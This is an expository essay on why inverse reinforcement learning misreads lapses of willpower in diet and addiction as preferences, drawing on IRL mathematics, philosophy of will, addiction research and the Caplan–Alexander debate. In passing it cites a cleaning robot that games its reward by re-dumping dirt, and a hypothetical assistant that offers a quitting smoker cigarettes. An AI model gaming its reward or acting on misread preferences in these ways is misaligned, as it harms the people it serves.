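# Why inverse reinforcement learning mistakes weak willpower for preference in diet and addiction

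## How inverse reinforcement learning turns choices into preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a goal, expressed as a numerical score, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL works backwards from recorded behaviour to the score that would explain it. Engineers use it to recommend driving routes and to train robots and self-driving cars, and some researchers have proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

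The method runs into trouble with people who act against their own plans. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and who regrets doing so. Suppose an observer has a complete log of this person's cigarettes and nothing else. The log shows someone who could have abstained each day and each day lit up. From that alone, the obvious conclusion is that the person would rather smoke than not, and every correct prediction of another cigarette will make the conclusion look safer. Yet a model can predict this person very well, as Evans and colleagues point out, and still fail to identify what the person values. (That assumes the wish to quit has a better claim than the smoking to be the real preference, which some people would dispute.)

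### Choices as evidence about reward

The mathematics behind the observer's conclusion uses a few basic terms. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as the time of day and whether there are cigarettes in the house. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *reward function* assigns each pair of state and action a number for how much the agent values it, and IRL uses this function to represent the agent's preferences. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state.

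A *behavioural model* is an assumed rule for how an agent's reward function, which nobody can see, produces its policy, which shows up in its behaviour. The simplest such rule is that the agent always takes the action with the highest value, meaning the reward now plus the rewards it can expect later as a result. IRL applies the rule in reverse, inferring the reward function from the policy.

In practice the observer weighs many candidate reward functions against each other. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, give the Bayesian form of the calculation. For a candidate reward function $R$ and a record of states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$,

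$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which is how plausible the observer found $R$ before seeing any actions. The second is the likelihood, the product of the probabilities that a person with reward function $R$ would have taken each recorded action. The observer shifts belief toward the reward functions that make the recorded actions more probable. The behavioural model supplies each $P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$ in the likelihood, so a mistake about how people choose directly affects the estimate of what they want.

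Perfect choice is too strict a rule for real people. If someone who nearly always picks the donut takes a salad once, that one salad has probability zero under every reward function that favours the donut, and the observer would have to throw all of them out. Most IRL work therefore assumes *noisily rational choice*, in which better options are likelier but errors occur:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

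Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Many versions also shrink the future term by a constant factor per time step. A higher noise parameter $\alpha$ means less noise, with purely random choice at zero and perfect choice at infinity. Machine-learning researchers call this formula softmax or Boltzmann choice, and economists call it the multinomial logit.

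The two groups disagree about what the noise is. According to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists usually assume that the person always takes the best option but responds to passing influences that the observer can't see. Bayesian IRL treats the same randomness as error in optimising. A day without a cigarette therefore counts as a passing whim under the first reading and a mistake under the second, even though the smoker who wants to quit would consider it a success.

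### Thirty donuts in forty days

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. An office worker chooses between a donut and a salad on 40 days, and takes the donut on 30 of them. Treat each day as a separate choice, with any later consequences (a sugar crash, better health) already folded into the reward for each option, so that value and reward are the same thing. Set the noise parameter to 1, and write $\Delta$ for the reward of the donut minus the reward of the salad. The choice formula becomes

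$$P(\text{donut}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{P(\text{donut})}{P(\text{salad})}.$$

The gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds. Rawat and Rust give the general version, in which the log of the ratio of two choice probabilities equals the difference between the two values. With odds of 30 to 10, the best estimate of $\Delta$ is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, in the donut's favour. Its standard error is $\sqrt{1/30 + 1/10}$, about 0.37, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.8, so the observer can already be fairly confident that the worker prefers donuts.

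The Bayesian calculation also strongly supports a preference for the donut. It compares three hypotheses: the donut is ahead by 1.10, the two options tie, or the salad is ahead by 1.10. The record is about 187 times as probable if the donut is ahead as if the options tie, and $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) times as probable as if the salad is ahead. So an observer who initially thought the salad hypothesis a million times as likely as the donut hypothesis would end up favouring the donut hypothesis by more than three thousand to one.

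If the observer watches for 400 days, ten times as long, and sees the worker choose a donut on 300 of them, the estimate is still $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The standard error falls to about 0.12, and the interval narrows to roughly 0.9 to 1.3. The calculation never uses information about whether the worker had resolved each morning to eat the salad. A contented donut eater and someone who breaks that resolution three days in four would leave identical records, so the formula would return 1.10 for both.

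Choices reveal only the gap between the two lunches' rewards, so adding 5 to both would change nothing. The size of the gap also depends on the noise parameter. With $\alpha = 2$, the same record would give a gap of 0.55. But the sign is the same for any positive $\alpha$, and the inferred preference for donuts depends only on the sign.

### From revealed preference to machine learning

The idea of inferring preferences from choices is much older than machine learning. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on observed choices, without reference to the buyer's mind. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first, and a consistent shopper will not later buy the second when the first is within her budget. Economists came to call this revealed preference. In his 2015 doctoral thesis,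 *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans lists revealed preference among the foundations of his work, along with IRL and cognitive science research on how people infer each other's goals.

Unlike Samuelson's shopper, real shoppers are often inconsistent. In 1973 Daniel McFadden gave economists a way to handle this by attaching probabilities to choices, and in 1987 John Rust (co-author of the survey above) extended it to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the next. Computer scientists reached the same problem by a different route about a decade later, and they knew of the economists' work. Stuart Russell's short 1998 paper *Learning agents for uncertain environments* cites papers by Rust and by Thomas Sargent.

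Andrew Ng and Russell then stated the problem in its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal, and found that there are always many. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. They proposed a heuristic for choosing among them, which was to pick the reward function that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This still assumed that the behaviour was optimal. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions, as in the formula above.

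Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity differently. Many patterns of behaviour would match the averages in a set of demonstrations, and they chose the one that required no further assumptions. The result is noisily rational choice applied to whole plans, with the probability of a plan proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They tracked 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers by GPS for 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. The algorithm starts with a guess at how much drivers like or dislike each feature of a route, such as motorways or hard left turns. It calculates how often a driver with those tastes would meet each feature, compares this with the GPS record, and adjusts the guess until the two agree. On 7,403 held-back trips, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance,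 against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

The same loop could run on a record of someone's smoking. It would raise the weight on smoking until the simulated person smoked as much as the real one.

The economists' and the computer scientists' methods have largely merged. Rawat and Rust show that a later form of the maximum-entropy method is nearly the same model as Rust's. The largest published application they know of estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

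IRL also looked attractive for a harder task, getting machines to pursue what people want. Writing down a reward function by hand is difficult even for a chore. In a well-known textbook example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. Human values are much more complicated, but with IRL nobody has to write them down, because the machine can estimate them from behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans, who name Russell as the most notable advocate of this proposal, add that the data are plentiful, since any record of human activity is a potential source. Russell and his colleagues later developed the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot doesn't know at the start what that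 reward is, so it has a reason to find out.

### Imitating someone and learning what they want

People use IRL for two purposes, and an error in the reward function matters very differently for each.

One purpose of inverse reinforcement learning is imitation. For example, an engineer records an expert parking a car, infers a reward function and trains a machine to maximise it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Ziebart and colleagues have a similar guarantee that if the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrator's on the features that determine reward, the learner does equally well, whatever the demonstrator's goal was. Because the reward function is only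 a means of reproducing the behaviour, a wrong one is harmless here if it predicts well.

This holds only while conditions stay roughly as they were during the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to walk by an imitation method and failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. Another ant, whose reward function the researchers had separated from the workings of the original body, found a way to crawl. So even an engineer who cares only about performance has some reason to want the right reward function. But the guarantees cover the ordinary case, where conditions stay similar, and much of IRL's practical success comes from such cases.

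The other purpose is to learn what someone wants. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir distinguished problems in which the goal is to learn the reward itself from problems in which the goal is to learn to act like an expert. Economists care about the first kind because they use estimated preferences to judge who gains and who loses from a policy. One study that Rawat and Rust cite inferred the preferences of Danish car owners and concluded that lower taxes on new cars, together with higher taxes on petrol, would leave most citizens better off. If a similar study of cigarettes treated smoking as proof that the smoker wanted to smoke, every cigarette that a tax prevented would count as a loss to the smoker, even if the smoker had been trying to give up.

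An assistant that acts on someone's behalf faces the same problem more directly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. Perhaps he is in denial about the risks or convinced that he would relapse whatever he did. A system that only predicts Bob's behaviour can safely assign a high reward to smoking, because its predictions will be right. A system meant to help Bob might use the same reward function and decide to offer him cigarettes at odd moments during the day. Steinhardt and Evans think it should not do this. They don't consider such restraint paternalistic, because they think Bob's smoking across all these circumstances doesn't establish that he values it.

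Standard IRL cannot draw that distinction because it assumes noisily rational choice, which allows for random errors but not for a person who errs in the same direction every day. Some researchers, including Evans and colleagues, have built behavioural models that do allow for such errors, but as recently as August 2026, Rawat and Rust found relatively little research on how to infer the rewards of people who are less than fully rational.

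## What separates a lapse of willpower from a preference

Saying that an observer has misread someone's preferences requires some idea of the correct reading. A person who orders tea generally wants it, enjoys it and is glad afterwards to have ordered it, so the word "preference" can refer to all three at once. When willpower fails, a person can have one of these without the others, and people who argue about whether a smoker "really" wants to smoke often mean different ones.

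### Six meanings of preference

The table compares the office worker who ate donuts on 30 days out of 40, assumed here to be on a diet, with a smoker who has decided to quit at the end of the month. It shows one way their preferences might look under six meanings of "preference".

| What "preference" could mean | The dieter | The smoker |
|---|---|---|
| What the person chooses | A donut on 30 days out of 40 | Fifteen cigarettes a day |
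| What the person craves | A donut, whenever she passes the tray | A cigarette with every coffee |
| What the person enjoys | The first few bites | The first cigarette of the day and few of the others |
| What the person endorses on reflection | Eating sensibly, with a donut now and then | Being a non-smoker |
| What the person planned in advance | Salad every working day | Smoking until the end of the month, then stopping |
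| What makes the person's life go better | A somewhat better diet | Stopping today |

An *endorsed preference* is a preference that a person, on reflection, wants to guide their choices. It can differ from the person's plan. The dieter would be content with an occasional donut, but she set a stricter rule because she finds strict rules easier to keep. The smoker's plan allows him to smoke today, though stopping at once would be better for his health. A lapse is a choice against a plan that the person still holds, so the fifteen cigarettes he smokes today are not a lapse. Smoking fifteen next month would be a lapse, unless he has given up the plan by then.

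Economists often use "preference" to mean only what a person chooses, and IRL that assumes noisily rational choice recovers something close to that. What makes a life go better is the hardest of the six to define. Philosophers disagree about whether it is just one of the others, such as enjoyment or getting what one endorses, or whether some things, such as health, are good for people whatever they think.

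### Frankfurt's three addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of endorsement in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, which are desires to do things, such as take a drug, and they also have desires about their own desires. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt called this a second-order volition. Wanting to feel the desire isn't enough. In his example, a doctor who treats addicts wants to know what a craving for the drug is like but doesn't want to act on it.

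Frankfurt then described three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. It loses every time, and he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The willing addict is just as dependent but is happy with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would try to bring it back. The wanton may also have conflicting desires, but he has no view about which of them should win. The stronger one moves him and he doesn't mind. (Frankfurt counted all animals other than humans, and very young children, as wantons.)

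All three could take the same doses of the same drug at the same times, and an observer who recorded only the doses could not tell them apart. But if offered a cure, the unwilling addict would accept it, the willing addict would refuse it, and the wanton would do whatever he wanted more at that moment.

In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still a desire, and asked why it should have more authority than the others. A man might wish he didn't want something only because his parents taught him to be ashamed of it. Frankfurt's scheme clearly describes how the unwilling addict is at odds with himself, but it needs a further argument to show that the higher desire is the one other people should help him satisfy.

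### Breaking a resolution

Philosophers have traditionally treated weakness of will as acting against one's own judgement about what is best, which the Greeks called *akrasia*. In *Intention and Weakness of Will*, Richard Holton (1999) argued that weakness of will is distinct from akrasia, and consists in abandoning a resolution too readily. A resolution, in his account, is an intention that someone forms to hold out against desires they expect to have later.

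Acting against one's judgement and breaking a resolution can each occur without the other. Someone who believes she ought to give up meat, but has never resolved to, acts against her judgement when she eats a burger, but breaks no resolution. The dieter might instead persuade herself, as she reaches the tray, that today is a special occasion, and for ten minutes sincerely judge the donut to be the best choice. She isn't acting against her judgement at that moment, but she has dropped her resolution in exactly the situation she made it for.

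This makes the definition of a lapse harder to apply, because it is unclear whether she "still holds" her plan during those ten minutes. Arguably she does if the plan comes back once the tray is out of sight and she has learned nothing new in between. There is no precise rule, and Holton relied on a judgement about when it is reasonable to reconsider.

Watson had earlier doubted whether weakness differs from compulsion. In *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977), he considered a woman who takes a drink although she thinks she shouldn't, and asked why she didn't resist. If she decided that resisting wasn't worth the effort, she seems to have changed her mind about what was best. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, she made an error of judgement. The remaining explanation is that she was unable to resist, which sounds like compulsion. Watson's solution was to call a person weak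 if normal self-control would have been enough to resist the desire, and compulsive if it would not.

Two decades later he came to doubt that any desire is literally irresistible. Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, explains the argument using the example of a slab of stone. If you try your hardest to move the slab and fail, you can't move it. But you can't try your hardest to resist your own desire, because part of you wants to give in, so you can't test in the same way whether the desire is irresistible. Pickard objects that the argument applies only to creatures that try to resist their desires, which rats don't, but she agrees with the conclusion. She thinks people with addictions have very strong cravings but still have some choice about whether to act on them.

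If she is right, we shouldn't define a lapse as an act that the person couldn't avoid. Defining it in terms of a plan leaves open whether they could have avoided it. It also separates a lapse from other reasons someone might eat a donut. They might have dropped their diet for good, perhaps because a doctor told them that their weight was fine. They might wrongly believe that the bakery has switched to a low-sugar recipe, so they think the donut fits their plan and wouldn't eat it if they knew the truth. Or they might never have been on a diet and simply like donuts.

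Real cases are often mixed. Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, holds a false belief if he denies the risks of smoking. But his expectation that he will relapse could be either another false belief or an accurate forecast of his own willpower.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that partly separate brain systems produce "wanting", a pull towards a reward, and "liking", the pleasure of getting it. In their account, wanting depends on the chemical messenger dopamine, and sights and sounds linked with the reward can trigger it.

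Cindy Wyvell and Berridge tested the separation in rats in 2000. They trained the rats to press a lever for sugar and, in other sessions, to associate a signal with the arrival of free sugar. They then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain, and gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered sugar. The rats already pressed more when the signal came on, and amphetamine made this increase much larger. The researchers also ran sugar solution into the rats' mouths, and amphetamine did not increase the licking movements that rats make in response to sweet tastes. The rats worked harder for sugar when something reminded them of it, but they didn't seem to like it any more.

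Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so that an addicted person can want a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less. That would fit a smoker who craves every cigarette but enjoys one in fifteen. The rat experiment supports the idea that wanting and enjoyment can separate. It doesn't show how far they have separated in any particular smoker, and facial movements are an indirect measure of pleasure even in rats.

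Some repeated behaviour may not express any current desire. Pickard describes a standard test for this. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it is full, and then put it back with the lever while dispensing no food. A full rat with little training presses less than a hungry one, presumably because it no longer wants the food. After long training, a full rat presses as much as a hungry one. Psychologists call this pressing habitual, meaning that the situation triggers it directly. It isn't completely rigid, since even a well-trained rat usually stops if it can taste the food it no longer wants. But an observer who explained every press by the value of the food would be wrong about what the full rat wants.

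### A contented glutton and a person with anorexia

Two people who are not ordinary dieters help test these definitions. The first is a contented glutton who eats several donuts a day, looks forward to them and enjoys them. He has considered the risks and decided that he prefers a shorter life with donuts to a longer one without, so he has no plan to cut down. He chooses, craves, enjoys and endorses eating donuts, and the only possible conflict is with what makes his life go better. He isn't lapsing. An observer could correctly infer from his record that he wants donuts, but a system that treated all overeating as weak willpower would mistake his preference for a lapse.

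Anorexia nervosa, in which people restrict their food to the point of dangerous weight loss, is a harder case. Imagine a woman with the illness who plans each meal and keeps to the plan for months despite her hunger. If willpower is the capacity to carry out a plan one endorses against a present desire, and she endorses hers, she has a great deal of it. One evening she eats a sandwich and despises herself for it. By the definition above, eating the sandwich is a lapse, even though it may have done her more good than anything else she did that week.

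An assistant that always treated cravings as the distortion and long-term plans as the real preference would help her starve, so that rule can't be right. A lapse is a failure by the standard of the person's own plan, and the plan may be a bad one.

Endorsement gives a less definite answer. Some people with anorexia hate the illness and want to be free of it. They resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, except that they can't stop restricting their food. Others defend the illness as their own choice. One could reply that starvation impairs reflection, so only what they would endorse when properly nourished should count. That seems sensible, but somebody then has to decide which conditions are good enough for reflection, and they might not accept the decision.

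The same trouble arises in milder form in people who are not ill. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2020) uses endorsement to explain what is wrong in addiction, but admits that the idea has awkward consequences. If every biological source of strong, unendorsed urges were a disease, then ordinary hunger would be a disease in a person of normal weight who wanted to be as thin as a supermodel.

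### The case for taking choices at face value

All of this assumes that someone can want one thing and repeatedly choose another. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006) that in most of what psychiatrists call mental illness, including alcoholism and drug abuse, people are choosing what they prefer. (Thomas Szasz was a psychiatrist who argued for decades that mental illness is a myth.) Applied to a heavy drinker, Caplan's argument goes roughly as follows.

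1. Whatever a person does, they either had to do it or wanted to do it.
2. If a change in incentives alone would change what they do, they were able to act differently.
3. Incentives do change how much heavy drinkers consume.
4. So heavy drinkers are able to abstain and prefer not to.
5. What they say about wanting to quit is no evidence against this, because they would have reason to say it anyway.

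Caplan starts from consumer theory, in which people have preferences and face constraints. A paralysed man faces a constraint, while an alcoholic, in Caplan's view, has an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, such as a career or a stable family.

He proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for doubtful cases. Pointing a gun at a paralysed man won't make him walk, but pointing one at an alcoholic will probably stop him drinking, which means he could have stayed sober all along. A later summary of the dispute on the economics website Econlib applies the test to food. Someone with an overeating disorder could put down the doughnut at gunpoint, but a diabetic couldn't bring their insulin to a normal level.

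Much weaker incentives also work. Caplan cites studies in which consumption of hard drugs is quite sensitive to price, and others in which a high percentage of heavy alcohol and drug users stopped abruptly in return for moderate payments. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had already gone further. In their theory of "rational addiction", addicts plan their consumption with the future in mind.

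The last premise deals with regret. Caplan observes that expressing remorse is an excellent way to avoid social and legal penalties. Writing on Econlib (2007), he imagines a man who has lost his wife and children through drink. The man gets some pity if he calls himself a fool, but horrified looks if he admits that he likes whiskey better than his family. He can keep drinking either way, so he gives up nothing by expressing remorse. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Caplan adds that people who sincerely wanted to change would pay for contracts that penalise them for failing, and he predicted that few people would buy them.

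Caplan has a serious reason for his position. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental illness until 1973, and Caplan thinks psychiatrists had mistaken their disapproval of a preference for evidence of an illness. Anyone who builds a system that can overrule people's choices as "errors" risks making the same mistake, for example about people who overeat.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a person can abstain to the claim that they prefer not to. The second claim follows if "preference" means whatever a person chooses among the options open to them, but then it is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about the other five meanings. It is possible to accept the first claim without the second. Pickard, for example, agrees with Caplan that people with addictions have some choice, but she still finds it puzzling that they keep using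 drugs when the drawbacks appear so much greater than the benefits.

### Alexander's reply and Caplan's answer

Alexander has replied to Caplan several times, beginning with *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), which compares a woman who has depression with an executive who has flu. Both miss work, can't concentrate and lie in bed when they get home, yet Caplan counts the woman's condition as a preference and the executive's as a constraint. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan answers that physical illness often changes both what people can do and what they want to do. When he has flu, he feels less like lifting weights and also can't lift as much.

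In his 2020 rejoinder, Alexander objects that flu is bad because it makes people feel too ill to work, not because of any effect on how much they can lift. He also argues that the gun test would classify symptoms of illness as preferences. He once had shingles without a visible rash and scratched himself constantly, but he would have sat on his hands if someone had threatened to shoot him. By Caplan's test, his scratching was a preference, and so is lying in a dark room and groaning during a migraine.

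In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander attacks the division between preferences and constraints by imagining a demon with a dimmer switch for the nerves in his legs. At 25%, he can shuffle along in extreme pain if the demon threatens to kill him. At 24%, he can't move however hard he tries. Caplan's test would count his immobility as a preference at 25%, because a threat can get him moving, and as a constraint at 24%. Alexander would rather say that the damaged nerves constrain him at both settings, because they make walking difficult and unpleasant. A craving might constrain a smoker in the same way without making it impossible to quit.

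Instead of Caplan's division, Alexander distinguishes "goals", preferences that people want to have, from "urges", preferences they would rather not have. He supposes that the brain compares the strengths of competing plans and carries out the strongest, and he gives the example of an imaginary alcoholic. The man's goal of staying sober and looking after his family has strength 100 and his urge to drink has strength 200, so he drinks. Medication lowers the urge to 180 and new friends at Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) raise the goal to 120, but the urge is still stronger. Therapy, a warning from his boss, a $20,000 deposit that he will lose if he drinks and a book about self-control raise the goal to 190, and he stops drinking. Then a friend dies and he drifts away from AA. The urge is stronger again, 200 to 170, and he relapses.

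Alexander doesn't claim that brains literally work like this, and the numbers are made up. But his example shows why we can't use Caplan's evidence from studies of prices and payments to tell which theory is right. A gun adds an enormous amount to the sober side of the scale, and a higher price or a cash payment adds a smaller amount, so both theories predict that drinkers will respond to incentives. The man in the example wants to look after his family throughout, but an observer who went by his choices alone would conclude that he preferred drink, then sobriety, then drink again.

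In his 2015 post, Alexander responds to the cheap talk argument by describing a drinker who goes to AA three times a week for three years, has a terrible day, gets drunk, and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. It would be absurd to go through all this just to hide a preference for drink. Caplan answers that people needn't be lying deliberately. They say "I can't come to your party" when they mean that they don't want to, and they hardly notice the difference. As for the suicide attempt, Caplan argues that remorse doesn't show that anyone was ill, since nobody concludes that Judas had a disease because he felt guilty about betraying Jesus and hanged himself.

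The reply is a good argument against calling the drinker sick, but it does little to show that his wish to stay sober was insincere. He put time and effort into three years of meetings, and economists normally accept that kind of behaviour as evidence. Caplan's suspicion is more plausible for people who say they want to quit but do nothing about it, and neither he nor Alexander has a good estimate of how many drinkers fall into each group. Caplan suggested on Econlib (2018) that "perhaps 95%" of alcoholics simply value drink more than family. Alexander thinks most people with substance problems want to be rid of them, but he is a psychiatrist, and people who consult one are not a random sample.

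Caplan concedes more than his slogan suggests. In 2006 he allowed that a model with conflicting selves might fit a moderate drug user who "wants to quit", though not a hardened addict who only wants to be left alone. In a March 2019 post on Econlib, he distinguished preferences from "meta-preferences", or preferences about what to prefer. He bets that many alcoholics would press a button to remove their craving if they could. But he argues that they prefer to drink given the cravings they have, and that a person's real preferences are the ones they actually have. He adds that nearly everyone wishes they were less lazy or more patient, and we don't call them ill.

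The two men largely agree about the alcoholic who would press the button. He could stop drinking today, he doesn't, and he wishes he didn't want to drink. They disagree about whether to call him ill and which of his wants to call a preference. IRL doesn't require an answer to the first question, but an assistant acting for him needs an answer to the second, because it has to decide whether to bring him a drink or help him find the button. Caplan himself expects many alcoholics to wish they were rid of the craving, but a log of their drinking doesn't record that wish.

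### Whether there is a rational self underneath

Behavioural economists, who study how people depart from textbook rationality, often treat the departures as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no good reason to believe that the inner agent exists. The same objection could be raised against someone who sides with Alexander and thinks that true preferences lie underneath the lapses, where a good enough method could uncover them.

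The objection matters for a dieter who takes a donut when the tray is at the front of the canteen and a salad when it is at the back. Correcting every error in her reasoning, including any about calories or health, would not settle how much the smell of a fresh donut should count against a slightly lower weight. There may be no fact about what she would choose without those errors. A method that subtracted a "bias" from her behaviour would still produce a number for her preference, but that number would depend on what the modeller had decided to count as bias.

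Someone can believe that people sometimes choose badly by their own standards without believing that each of them has an inner agent with a complete and consistent ranking of the options. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they are attacking.

A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. If purified preferences are the ones that would make a person's attitudes fit together, we no longer have to imagine a perfect reasoner inside the head, which was the oddest part of the account. But coherence alone doesn't determine which attitude should change. A smoker who wants to quit and keeps smoking could become coherent by giving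 up either cigarettes or the wish to quit.

A person lapses when she makes a choice that goes against a plan she actually has. This requires much less than either side of this debate supposes, since she can do it without having a complete ranking of donuts and salads. A lapse is also less informative than either side supposes. An observer who knows that the dieter broke her plan on 30 days has reason to doubt that those choices show what she endorses, but can't work out from this how much reward she attaches to a salad, which IRL has to express as a number.

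## Models of eating, smoking and drinking against one's own plan

To estimate how much the dieter values a healthy lunch, an observer needs a behavioural model in which someone can plan one thing and do another. Economists and psychologists have proposed several, mostly to explain addiction, procrastination or undersaving. The researchers disagree about whether a person who keeps smoking has made a mistake.

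### Hyperbolic discounting

People usually give less weight to a reward the longer they have to wait for it. *Exponential discounting*, the standard model of this, multiplies a reward by the same factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay, so a reward $d$ steps away has weight $\gamma^d$. *Hyperbolic discounting* gives it the weight $1/(1+kd)$ instead, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. With $k=1$, the weights at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The first step of delay halves the value of a reward, but the second takes away only a third of what is left, and the third only a quarter.

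Suppose the dieter can have a donut or a vegetarian meal. The donut gives her +10 when she eats it and −8 a step later, when she feels sluggish and remembers her diet. The meal gives her +2 and then +6. (Evans and colleagues also give each restaurant an immediate and a delayed reward.) Without discounting, the meal is better, with a total reward of 8 compared with 2 for the donut. With hyperbolic discounting and $k=1$, her preference depends on when she is asked.

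| When she compares them | Donut | Vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|
| Without discounting | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| One step before the counter | 10/2 − 8/3 ≈ 2.33 | 2/2 + 6/3 = 3 |
| At the counter | 10 − 8/2 = 6 | 2 + 6/2 = 5 |

So she goes to the canteen intending to have the meal, but at the counter she takes the donut. She has learned nothing new on the way, and neither lunch has changed. That afternoon, when she thinks about tomorrow's lunch, she will favour the meal again.

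Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the person also prefers the donut at the counter, by 6 to 5. One step earlier, every term is half as large, so the person still prefers the donut, by 3 to 2.5, and would have planned to eat it. Robert Strotz worked on this problem in the 1950s. In general, exponential discounting is the only kind under which the passage of time alone never changes how someone ranks two options.

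The reversal occurs for any $k$ between 0.75 and 3, not just $k = 1$. Below that range, the dieter is patient enough to choose the meal even at the counter, and above it she already wants the donut one step earlier. If she decides two steps ahead, she prefers the meal however large $k$ is.

In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, they want the $100 instead. Hyperbolic discounting gives this pattern for any $k$ above 0.1 per day. Experimenters have seen people reverse their choices this way, an important reason many behavioural scientists think a hyperbola describes human discounting better than an exponential curve.

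### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Someone with these preferences also behaves differently depending on whether she expects the reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. She can go home at any point before exercising, for a reward of 0. Her $k$ is 1.

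Before she buys, the plan to join and exercise is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, which is better than going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent that deal with this reversal differently.

- A *resolute* agent works out the best plan at the start and sticks to it. She joins and exercises.
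- A *naive* agent makes the best plan from wherever she is and assumes that she will follow it. She joins, makes a new plan once she has paid, and goes home.
- A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts what she will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. She knows that she wouldn't exercise, so she never joins.

Judged from the start, the resolute agent gets 1, the sophisticated agent 0 and the naive agent −1. Skalse and Abate prove that all three would behave identically under exponential discounting, so economists who assume it don't need to ask which kind of agent a person is. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three best describes real people.

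A sophisticated dieter foresees her temptation, but once she is at the counter she finds a donut as attractive as a naive dieter does, and takes it. She can only do better by acting earlier. Evans and colleagues imagine two diners who both want to reach a vegetarian café. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and stops there. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If there were no other route and the temptation was too strong for her, Beth would go straight to a different donut shop that was slightly closer, so her foresight would only make her give in sooner.

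The resolute agent resembles someone who keeps a resolution in Holton's sense, but she has to remember when she made her plan. Skalse and Abate prove that in some situations no resolute agent can decide from her present circumstances alone, because the right action in the same place can depend on how long ago she started.

These definitions only partly capture the idea of a lapse. At the counter, the naive dieter ranks the donut first, and nothing in the mathematics represents a plan that she still holds. She is like the dieter who sincerely judges, for ten minutes, that today is a special occasion. A sophisticated agent never breaks her plans, because she only makes plans she will keep. But she might smoke every day, as she predicted, and still wish each evening that she could stop herself from smoking the next day.

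### The cost of resisting

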